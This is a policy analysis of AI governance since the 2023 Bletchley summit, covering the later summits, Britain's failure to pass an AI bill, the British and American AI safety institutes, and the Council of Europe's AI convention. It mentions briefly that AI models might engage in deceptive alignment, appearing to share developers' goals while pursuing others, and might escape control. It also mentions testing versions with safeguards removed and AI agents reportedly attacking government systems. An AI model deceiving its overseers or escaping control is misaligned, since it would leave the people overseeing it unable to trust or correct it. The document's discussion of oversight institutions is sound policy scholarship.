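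No other summit text contained as strong a commitment on catastrophic risk, but each company would choose its own threshold and judge its own compliance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted such frameworks, so the promise required little new from them. The governments' separate declaration called for safety, innovation and inclusivity, and China did not sign it.

France hosted the next summit, the AI Action Summit, in Paris in February 2025. China signed the closing statement this time, but the United States and Britain refused. The statement focused on open access to AI, jobs and the environment, and no longer warned of catastrophic harm. British officials complained that it did too little on national security and was unclear about global governance, which suggests they wanted more about risk. But Opinio Juris' *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International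 Governance of AI Safety* (2025) presents Britain's refusal as part of a turn away from AI safety and towards the new American administration's priorities.

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The United States and China both endorsed its declaration, which dealt mostly with access to AI, skills and economic development. The declaration was also voluntary and did not feature catastrophic risk prominently.

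Over the four summits, governments first warned of catastrophe, companies then made promises about it, and the subject later largely disappeared. This fits Downs's pattern of alarm followed by declining interest. But the hosts and the American president had also changed. France wanted investment and India wanted access to the technology, and neither had much reason to repeat Sunak's message.

### The British bill

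In February 2024 Sunak's government said it expected every country to want some mandatory rules for the most capable models "in time". Taylor Wessing's *UK AI and data legislation announced in King's Speech* mentions persistent rumours of a Conservative bill that would have made AI companies' voluntary safety testing compulsory. The Conservatives had published no such bill when they lost the July election.

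Labour had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Peter Kyle, its technology spokesman in opposition, had mocked Sunak as an "inaction man" after Bletchley. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's plans, mentioned "appropriate legislation" for developers but listed no AI bill. Kyle brought no bill for binding regulation to Parliament as technology secretary.

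By the autumn ministers were looking to AI for economic growth. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was the guest at the November cabinet meeting that agreed the government's commitment to AI. A year earlier, Hassabis had briefed Sunak on whether AI threatened human existence. In January 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, wrote that Britain would "test AI long before we regulate". IAPP (2026) reported that the King's Speech of 13 May 2026 again contained no AI bill.

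Andy Burnham, Starmer's successor, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to develop a "global code" for AI. His AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn of 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes a lawyer who thought this was an overstatement. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks being sued by the owners, but that risk falls well short of a ban.

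MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the British framework in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The government has no statutory power to obtain a model for testing, to require reports of serious incidents or to halt a release. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, still rejected a new law, saying it was "not as easy" as passing one and watching the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*).

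### Why so much attention produced no law

Lack of time explains a good deal about Bletchley itself. Sunak gave his officials about five months to prepare, and governments usually need years to negotiate a treaty. But governments have since held three more summits without starting on a binding text, and Labour has had more than two years to write the bill it promised.

There was also no proposal ready in 2023, and Kingdon would expect a policy window to close if nobody has a worked-out plan for it. British officials had spent years preparing to regulate uses of AI through existing agencies. The pause letter had called for new regulators, certification and liability rules, and researchers had begun to write about regulating frontier models according to the computation used to train them, but nobody had turned these ideas into a British text that ministers found workable. By 2025 Ritchie and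 colleagues had outlined a regime with duties on safety, cybersecurity and transparency, and in 2026 the Commons committee made recommendations on each of its ten gaps, but the government still didn't want a bill.

Companies clearly had access to ministers, but it is harder to show that they influenced the result. Voluntary testing suited developers that already had safety policies, and Kyle said in office that he was dealing with companies that outspent the British state on innovation. This is what Culpepper would predict if voters weren't watching, and the Institute for Government judged in *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* that the electorate was unlikely to notice the summit much. But no evidence shows that a company blocked a bill, and ministers may simply have concluded that Britain was the more dependent side.

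Rivalry between the United States and China contributed a lot to that conclusion. It encouraged vague texts at the summits, because Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, and Beijing and Washington could both sign a text only if it left them free to follow their own laws. Britain depends on models that foreign companies build largely outside its jurisdiction. Reynolds said the difficulty would be if Britain legislated and "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, replied that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. The EU has done that, but its market is much bigger. Ritchie and colleagues warn that companies might leave Britain if it asked for something they weren't already doing elsewhere.

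Dependence on foreign developers seems the best explanation for the missing bill, since it has applied under three prime ministers, whether or not a proposal was ready. It also helps explain why the most important binding measure of that week came from Washington. Just before the summit, President Biden issued an executive order requiring American developers of models more advanced than any yet built to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. The companies were under American jurisdiction, and he could act under existing powers. Jeremy Wright, a former British digital minister, had predicted that international consensus would form only around the broadest principles and that countries would probably have to act nationally first. Biden's order was a national measure of this kind, but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

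*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper by Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), lists four things that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance: how people frame it, whether someone has concentrated and legitimate authority, whether institutions for coordination exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. The Bletchley summit had the framing it needed, but it had no institution that could turn agreement into rules, and the US, Chinese and British governments had very different incentives.

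Awareness of the stakes among leaders is therefore not sufficient for binding rules, though this case doesn't show whether it is necessary. A defender of the awareness claim could argue that Sunak's concern was unusual, since he had to press other governments to adopt the word "catastrophic", or shallow, since he was also thinking about his legacy. Wider alarm might have worked better, but when Britain had something closer to it in the autumn of 2026, Reynolds still refused to make testing before release a legal duty. By then, an Anthropic researcher's resignation had brought superintelligence to public notice, AI agents had reportedly attacked government systems in three countries, and the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, wanted such testing to become normal.

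### Do soft agreements prepare the way for law?

Supporters of the summits can reply that law follows declarations and voluntary commitments. Three British plans offer some evidence of this, though none has become law. The rumoured Conservative bill would have built on voluntary testing, and the Tony Blair Institute proposed a narrow bill based on developers' existing commitments. Ritchie and colleagues wanted British rules to follow the Seoul commitments in particular, because companies would then face few new demands.

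The EU offers a little more support. In its 2025 code of practice, it asks developers of the most capable models for a written safety framework much like those companies promised in Seoul. But the European Parliament approved the AI Act two months before the Seoul summit, so the summit can't be the reason the Act's duties exist, though it may have influenced how companies comply with them.

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, makes a different case for going slowly. Leicht argues that binding rules impose burdens before they bring benefits, so early attempts leave behind an organised opposition. Safety institutes provoke much less resistance, and governments will listen to them when the risks become more concrete. That was a reasonable strategy in 2024. By December 2026 the British institute had earned a hearing, and it had found that two OpenAI tools could break its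 hardest hacking test in five hours. But its access to new models still depends on the companies' goodwill. Some delegates at Bletchley had expected this voluntary arrangement to become law, but it has become an argument against legislation. Constantin cites a *Guardian* report that officials fear the institute could lose its early access to American tools if a new regulator is created.

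## The British and American AI safety institutes since 2023

In the autumn of 2023, Britain and the United States each set up a government body to test AI models. Neither has the power to regulate. Downs expected agencies founded near a peak of alarm to outlast that alarm, and so far both have, despite a change of government in each country. But an agency can survive while its work changes, and the American institute has changed much more than the British one.

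### What keeps a government body alive

In 1976, Herbert Kaufman published the classic study of how long agencies last. Of 175 American federal organisations that existed in 1923, he found that 148 still existed fifty years later. He thought several things kept them going, including a basis in law, budgets that start each year from the previous year's figure, staff who defend their jobs, and outside groups that would object to closure.

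David Lewis argued that Kaufman's method made agencies look safer than they are, because it missed any body that began and ended between the two dates. Lewis found that 62 per cent of the American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had closed, and that changes in who held power were one of the main causes. A body that exists only by executive order or a minister's decision is especially vulnerable, since the next president or minister can undo it alone. Daniel Carpenter, in his history of American agencies, adds that reputation matters too, because politicians risk a backlash if they overrule an agency that many different groups regard as expert.

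A legal basis doesn't help much without money. Congress set up its Office of Technology Assessment by statute in 1972, stopped funding it in 1995, and never repealed the law.

By these standards both AI institutes started out weak, because neither had a statute of its own. Their main strengths were expert staff and an unusual group of supporters, the companies whose models they test.

### Britain's institute under two names

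The British institute grew out of Sunak's £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. According to the OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), the taskforce began operating in April 2023, and the institute that succeeded it that November was the world's first government-backed AI safety body.

Labour kept the institute after winning the 2024 election, but changed its name. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in a statement of 24 February 2025 that "security" better described what the staff had always worked on (UK Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). He said their work did not centre on freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks they studied. He also announced a new criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, and closer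 ties with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre.

Kyle somewhat understated the change by presenting it as only a new name, since he was also announcing new work. Citing the international report that Yoshua Bengio led, he still warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and said that the government could not ignore this. In July 2026 the OECD still listed "deceptive alignment" among the institute's research subjects. Deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others, is one of the main worries of people who fear losing control of AGI. Officially, the British institute had added crime and security work without giving up its original purpose.

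The British institute's legal position is no stronger than it was in 2023. Kyle could rename the institute by announcing a new name, because it belongs to his department and no Act of Parliament defines it. A later minister could close it in much the same way. It tests models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and others, before and after release, but only because the companies agree.

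Its budget has held up surprisingly well for a body without a statute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from July 2026, gives it almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. The American body then had about $15 million for the year, which would put British funding at a little under $90 million. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, gives a ratio of about eight to one, but it counts only the $10 million that Congress provides. That would put the British figure at about $80 million, fairly close to the first estimate.

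The institute's leaders have also been well connected in government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser in July 2026, and an interim director appointed in September 2025 had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. In Transformer's view, the institute has more influence across government than the American centre, although neither body has regulatory powers. Carpenter's account would predict this, because the turn towards security gave other agencies a reason to value the institute's expertise, and prime ministers tend to listen to those agencies.

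### Biden's order and the body that outlived it

President Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. *Trump's AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did* (Goldman, 2026) describes how the order's requirement to report safety tests of the largest models rested on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. The initial reporting threshold was 10^26 operations, ten times the level at which the EU later presumed that a model was especially capable.

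To carry out other parts of the order, the Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and standards but does not regulate. A 2024 appropriations bill included up to $10 million for the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed that year to let it test their models.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit that nobody would win the future "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, stepped down soon after the inauguration.

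The binding duty to report safety tests lasted less than fifteen months because it rested on an executive order, which Trump could revoke with a signature. The institute survived, even though it could not compel anyone to do anything. It was part of a much older agency, had money from Congress, and had agreements that companies seemed happy to continue. A legal duty that rests on an executive order may therefore be more fragile than a new institute. People who want AI rules usually consider an institute second best to a legal duty, which is reasonable if the duty comes from a statute.

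In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed within NIST, and NIST (2025) called it industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. The administration's AI Action Plan, published a month later, recommended many tasks for CAISI but has no legal force.

By March 2026, CAISI's chief of staff was presenting five areas of work at a meeting of NIST's advisers. NIST (2026) lists them as:

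- helping the American economy adopt AI;
- shaping conditions abroad so that other countries adopt American AI;
- tracking competition with China;
- supporting secure deployment of American AI;
- protecting American AI from adversaries.

None of the five mentions loss of control or mass casualties, but much of the technical programme had continued under a description that the new administration could accept. Staff were still testing models, and CAISI had published an evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek and asked for comments on how to deploy AI agents securely. Its head of AI safety was Paul Christiano, who had led work on model alignment at OpenAI.

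### What happened when attention returned

In April 2026 the administration began to worry about the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The centre was an obvious source of advice, but it had just lost its director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had held the job for four days. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. Unnamed officials told reporters that nobody had informed them of the appointment. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him at the end of the month.

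On 5 May the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* adds that the centre had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the AI Action Plan, which gave it arrangements with five leading developers. The centre also said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*, staff could test models in classified settings and study versions with reduced safeguards or none. Access to those versions matters because a test of the public version may show only that the model refuses a dangerous request, not what it could do if someone got round the refusal.

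The software industry welcomed the agreements. BSA, which had campaigned against the EU's duties for model developers, called CAISI the "right institutional home" for this work and stressed that companies would take part voluntarily. A month later, OpenAI asked for a stronger centre. Such support makes a president less likely to close the centre. It may do less to help the centre gain legal powers, since companies like the arrangement partly because they can refuse to take part.

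Then the centre began to lose influence within the government. In May the Commerce Department removed the details of the new agreements from its website without explanation. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for testing what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The following week *The Wall Street Journal* reported that officials, including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the government put the order into effect.

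Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites officials' growing fear that people would use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or biological weapons. That is a fair reason to withhold some details, since a full account of how a model breaks into a system might help attackers, but it doesn't require silence about a model's overall abilities. Some people in the administration also complained that the order gave a new group work that CAISI already did, so rivalry between offices probably played some part.

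On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter asking the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible (Senator Ted Budd's office, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He focused mostly on China, arguing that the centre's published work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. The mission that Lutnick gave CAISI in 2025 thus won it support from a senator who might have said little in defence of an AI safety institute.

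CAISI has continued to publish some of its work, so the Associated Press's description of a centre that "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July and released on 17 July (NIST, 2026), found that this Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and that its safeguards were mixed. The centre has since published draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, with comments open until February 2027. But it seems to have stopped publishing results on American models, which matter most to anyone who wants a check on the leading developers.

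Fall left CAISI in July after three months. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head, according to Johnson's *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*, and the centre still had no permanent head in November. By then it had been renamed again. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports that Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" here means AI, so the new name doesn't show that anyone had become more worried about machines that outthink people.

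In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. About six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. By November staff were reporting informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press.

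Some observers think the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. This is plausible, because its distance from the White House had not helped it. Transformer found that the centre played only a minor part in the decisions to put export controls on Anthropic's models and to delay an OpenAI release. Fall had received a briefing, and his office seems to have tested the Anthropic model a few days before it went offline, but a contest between senior officials and business leaders mattered more.

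Critics worry that officials could alter or bury findings that embarrass the industry. This concern is hard to dismiss because Cairncross helped impose the halt on publication and would now supervise the people it affected.

The quiet months after the American centre's conversion in 2025 were in some ways easier for it than the busy ones of 2026, although Downs's cycle suggests that an agency is most at risk when interest fades. At first, a small technical staff tested models and published results without much interference. Once AI became urgent, powerful officials wanted to control the testing themselves, which shows that Schattschneider's warning about widening conflicts applies inside governments too.

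### Money and the bills in Congress

A statute could protect the centre from the next reorganisation. On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the centre into law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately.

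Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient. He proposed $100 million and then withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer's sources blame a procedural rule that stops a bill from exceeding a ceiling set by the appropriations committee. The bill, which has not become law, would also order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and have more authority.

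IFP, a Washington think tank that wants a bigger centre, estimated the cost of the tasks in the AI Action Plan by adding up spending on staff, computing and contracts. Its estimates make the committee's figure look low.

| Funding for the American centre | Per year |
|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | up to $10 million |
| The same with half of a two-year government technology loan | about $15 million |
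| The committee's bill | $20 million |
| IFP's estimate for a minimal centre | $26 million |
| Trump's budget request for 2027 | $27 million |
| IFP's estimate for doing all its tasks | $84 million |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million |

Congress was therefore considering less than the president had requested, and the administration had prepared that request before Mythos came out. IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if its centre received the same share of government spending as Britain's. This is a weak comparison, because a test costs about the same in a large country as in a small one. The $84 million estimate is more useful, and it happens to be close to what Britain spends.

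Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have also drafted a much broader bill, the Great American AI Act. It would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST but keep it within the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. Frontier developers would need a licensed auditor but wouldn't have to follow the auditor's advice. They had not introduced the full bill by July, and its preemption clause, which would block many state AI laws, had put off most Democrats.

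The committee's bill would give the centre legal protection but do little about its lack of power, because companies could still ignore it. Protection would nonetheless help a body that has had three names in three years, particularly if it makes it easier to recruit people who could earn far more at an AI company.

### The two institutes compared

| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Safety" until February 2025, then "Security" | "Safety" until June 2025, then "Standards and Innovation", and now "Super Intelligence" |
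| Mission | Misuse, crime, national security and risks from the models themselves | "Demonstrable risks" to national security, help for industry, competition with China |
| Money | Roughly $80–90 million a year | $10 million a year, plus a temporary loan |
| Independence | Part of a ministry, with no statute; publishes its methods and findings | Part of NIST, with no statute; White House supervision and limits on publication |
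| Influence | Close links to the prime minister and security agencies; developers report its findings | Wide access to models, but a small part in the main decisions of 2026 |

The phrase "demonstrable risks" comes from NIST's page on its *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*, which gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. It is much harder to demonstrate that a future model will escape control than that a model writes working attack code, so the wording favours misuse over loss of control, the danger that most concerns people who worry about AGI. The same page gives the centre the job of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which could include the EU's AI rules.

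The difference in influence is harder to measure. Transformer points out that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic published with recent models list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American one. This suggests that the British institute has more influence, but the American centre can test in classified settings and may have passed on findings that the companies could not publish. Johnson also rates the American centre's standing more highly, and describes its work as one of the White House's main ways of deciding which models are a real advance. Perhaps officials used the centre's measurements but left its staff out of the decisions.

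Money explains some of the gap, since a team three times as large will find more flaws, but it doesn't explain the dismissal of Burns or the halt to publication. Lewis's finding about political turnover seems more relevant. Both countries changed government, but Labour didn't object to the institute it inherited, while Trump's advisers associated the American institute with Biden and later with Anthropic, which had hired several former Biden officials, including Kelly.

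The international network of institutes has changed in a similar way, judging by its publications. The OECD lists bodies in the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore that followed the British model and joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, but its technical cooperation continues. According to NIST, it has published key practices and open questions for measuring AI under the new name. NIST's recent announcements also include joint work between the British and American institutes. A list of publications can't show whether members still share what they find about dangerous models, which was a large part of the network's purpose.

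### Did the turn to security save the institutes?

People who see the change as drift have a strong case in the United States. A body founded to make AI safe now promotes American AI abroad and may not tell the public much about the models that matter most. Goldman notes that the 2026 testing push was much more about immediate threats to national security than about existential danger. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Goldman that evaluations could become "another political tool" for the administration.

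One argument for the renaming is that a body with "safety" in its title might not have survived 2025. Trump had revoked Biden's order within hours of taking office, and Vance was mocking safety in front of other governments. The centre for "standards and innovation" kept its technical staff and its contacts with developers, so the government had people who could test Mythos when it suddenly wanted them. Nobody can check what would have happened without the new name. Lutnick decided on the conversion, and nothing suggests that the staff planned it to disguise safety work, though it may have had that effect.

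Preserving the centre also did less for the country's readiness than this argument implies. The centre, with $15 million, could not prevent the problems IFP describes: a hastily assembled task force, an impromptu meeting with the heads of banks, and a federal cybersecurity agency that still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

The argument for drift is weaker in Britain, because the institute has kept its interest in models that might act against their developers' wishes, and it still publishes. It didn't need the security label to survive, since no British government had threatened it, but the label probably made it more useful to other departments.

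Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI, told Transformer that nothing might happen for a while, and that a frightening event could then create sudden interest in "beefing up CAISI". Mythos was roughly that kind of event. By November it had helped bring CAISI new testing agreements and closer White House supervision, but Congress was still giving the centre $10 million a year.

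## The Council of Europe's convention on AI

Governments were also negotiating a treaty on AI around the time of the Bletchley summit, and far fewer people noticed. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, sponsored the talks. Unlike the summit declarations, its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which aims to protect human rights and democratic government, would create legal duties for the countries that join. People often call it the first binding treaty on AI, but it isn't in force because only the EU has ratified it.

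### From study group to treaty

The Council of Europe, best known for the European Convention on Human Rights, has also sponsored treaties on data protection and cybercrime that countries outside Europe have joined. Its ministers took up AI in May 2019, three and a half years before ChatGPT's release. That September they set up an expert committee, CAHAI, to study whether a legal framework was feasible. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) reconstructs what followed, using official documents and seven interviews, most of them with people who took part.

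In December 2020 CAHAI argued for a new binding treaty. Most participants in a public consultation the following spring agreed, though some companies and technical experts feared that rigid rules would hold back innovation or soon be out of date. A new committee, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, took over in January 2022 and in June received a mandate to negotiate the treaty. All 46 member states could vote. Observers such as the United States, Canada and Japan could not, but they had a good deal of influence.

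Negotiations were slow to start. The European Commission spoke for the EU's 27 members and did not want the treaty to conflict with the AI Act, which was still in draft. According to Hoxtell, Commission officials deliberately delayed the talks until the member states gave them a mandate in November 2022, so serious bargaining began only in the spring of 2023. The committee finished the text in March 2024. CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the Council adopted it on 17 May. The treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September.

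ChatGPT therefore did not influence the decision to write a binding treaty, but negotiators bargained over the treaty's contents during the surge of interest in AI that followed ChatGPT's release.

### Who was paying attention

The evidence on public attention is indirect but mostly suggests that few people noticed the treaty. Hoxtell describes the Council of Europe as less visible than the European Commission in debates about AI rules. Even specialist outlets confused the Council of Europe with the EU. Biometric Update's *NGOs critical of biometrics technology excluded from process* called the convention an EU treaty in its headline, and Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* described the Council of Europe's 46 members as EU member states. Agence Europe's *European Union among first signatories of Council of Europe’s Framework Convention*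 was item 22 of 28 in that day's bulletin, although this may only reflect how the editors sort stories.

The treaty also competed for attention with the AI Act, which the European Parliament approved the week negotiators finished their work in Strasbourg. The Act would affect companies much more directly.

Specialists followed the talks closely. In January 2023 Statewatch published a confidential draft and several governments' comments on it in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Euractiv, a news outlet that covers EU policy, kept reporting leaks from the negotiations. A year later hundreds of AI experts signed an open letter urging negotiators not "to abdicate our rights", according to CADE's *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*. The convention's signing also got some coverage in the technology press. Engadget's *The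 US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* called the convention an "AI safety treaty".

Parliaments became involved late. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, commented on the finished draft. The European Parliament voted on the convention only in 2026, long after the text was final. It gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions, according to European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

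These examples suggest that the convention got little public attention, while rights groups, some AI experts and the officials responsible for it cared a good deal, though a count of press articles would be better evidence. Those officials weren't mainly concerned with AGI. The Biden administration hoped to get democracies to agree on how governments should and shouldn't use AI, and one of Hoxtell's interviewees saw the treaty as a possible tool in the contest with China.

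### What the parties would have to do

The convention, as published by the Council of Europe (2024), applies to governments rather than directly to companies. Each party must "adopt or maintain" measures that:

- keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, and seek to prevent people from using it to undermine democratic institutions;
- give people enough information to contest a decision made with an AI system that could significantly affect their rights, and let them complain to an authority;
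- identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, with tests before a system's first use "where appropriate".

Each party must also assess whether any uses of AI need a moratorium or a ban, but it makes that decision itself.

The word "maintain" means that a country whose laws already do these things would not have to change them. The official explanatory report says that no provision is intended to create new human rights. The legal analysis *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Stoyanova, 2025) finds that the article on protecting human rights adds little to law that was already uncertain. But Stoyanova doesn't think general duties are always weak. The AI Act's more precise categories let some systems escape the "high-risk" label, for example by performing only a "narrow procedural task". The convention has no such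 label, and judges could use its principles to interpret existing human rights law.

The convention does not mention AGI, loss of control or mass casualties. The preamble encourages governments to consider wider risks, including those to health, the environment and jobs, but the duties concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) concludes that the eight jurisdictions in its sample that negotiated or signed the convention took on no obligation directed at general-purpose models by doing so.

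The convention exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing or similar work could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This exemption matters a great deal to people worried about AGI. Depending on how a court read "available for use", a company's most advanced model could remain largely outside the treaty until release, even if the company was already using it to build the next one. The parties would still have to exchange relevant information about serious risks that arise in research.

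The convention's monitoring is weak. Each party must give an independent national body the powers and resources to oversee compliance, and must report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the text and help to settle disputes amicably. The convention gives it no inspectors and no power to impose fines, and does not set up a court. A party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

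The rest depends on rules the parties have not yet written. Hoxtell thinks the Conference could become a useful forum if the first countries to ratify agree on detailed reporting and let outside groups take part. But asking for too much disclosure may deter other countries.

### The fight over companies

Governments argued most about whether the convention should cover private companies. EU officials wanted it to cover them by default, but were prepared to let countries opt out. The United States wanted the treaty to cover public bodies and let each country choose whether to extend it to companies.

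The United States had a legal reason for its proposal as well as a political one. Congress had passed no general AI law, and Biden could do much more by executive order about how federal agencies used AI than about what companies did with it. His negotiators could accept rules for government contractors because the administration already had authority over them. Euractiv's *EU's AI ambitions at risk* (2023) pointed out that the American proposal would also spare governments embarrassment. Countries normally have to declare that they are opting out of part of a treaty, but with an opt-in they could exempt their companies without announcing it.

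The dispute stalled the talks in January 2024. According to Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*, the United States and allies including Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. In an open letter published as ARTICLE 19's *EU AI convention must not contain rights carve outs*, a coalition of rights groups asked negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally.

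Article 3(1)(b) contains the compromise. Each party must "address risks and impacts" from private companies' activities, either by applying the convention's principles and obligations to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

Hoxtell describes this as the opt-in that the United States wanted, while The Loop's *What the Council of Europe’s new treaty tells us* calls the second choice an opt-out. Neither label quite fits, because a party can't ignore the risks that companies create. But the explanatory report allows a party to rely on voluntary measures, so a government might be able to meet its obligation through a code of conduct that companies could refuse to sign. Stoyanova finds it hard to distinguish clearly between the two choices. The Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the text did not cover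 public and private actors "to an equal extent", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

The choices so far show how much the duties could differ between countries. Norway declared that it would apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies. The EU said it would do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

### National security and the closed drafting room

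The United States wanted a stricter treaty than the EU did, one that also covered national security. Its officials argued that governments which respect human rights shouldn't exempt their security services. They also thought that if the treaty covered national security, countries such as China couldn't join without accepting limits on how they used AI for that purpose. The EU refused, because its member states keep control over their own security and had just insisted on a similar exemption in the AI Act.

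The EU won that argument. A party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, although the text says that such activities should still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence at all. These exemptions cover some of the uses that most worried rights groups, such as AI surveillance by intelligence agencies.

Representatives of civil society, universities and companies could speak in the committee's full meetings, but they had little chance to influence the wording because governments kept them out of the group that drafted the text. Statewatch blames the United States for this. According to Hoxtell, Britain and some EU countries also wanted confidentiality, and the Commission gave way after at first preferring an open process. Officials said that they needed to speak frankly and finish quickly, and that leaks were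 making negotiation harder.

Hoxtell credits campaigners with securing the requirement to assess effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the wording on environmental assessments in the explanatory report. These gains were modest compared with what campaigners lost on companies and national security.

### Did low attention make the duties weak?

The published drafts show how much the text changed.

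| Subject | First draft, June 2022 | Working draft, July 2023 | Final text, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies | Covered directly | No longer covered directly | Each party chooses how to address the risks |
| Individual rights | To see relevant records, get human review and know when they are dealing with AI | Mainly to know when they are dealing with AI | Parties "seek to ensure" that people know |
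| Levels of risk | Three, with bans possible for unacceptable risks | None | None, but parties must consider whether to ban some uses |

The convention became weaker while public interest in AI was rising, but this is only weak evidence against the view that attention makes rules stricter. The committee's chair and secretariat prepared the early drafts, and governments did most of their bargaining later. Proposals often lose some of their strictest provisions once the countries they would bind start to negotiate. The committee had also dropped the three risk levels by January 2023, before that bargaining really began.

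Culpepper's account of quiet politics offers a different explanation, since business got a treaty it could accept, but companies hardly had to lobby for it. Meta, Microsoft and IBM were among those that took part, and Hoxtell reports that private-sector representatives said little because they realised early that the treaty would not cause them problems. American companies expected no new rules from it, while European ones would have to follow the AI Act anyway. Far fewer company representatives came to the full meetings after July 2023. The limits on Biden's authority and the US threat not to sign produced most of what lobbyists might have wanted.

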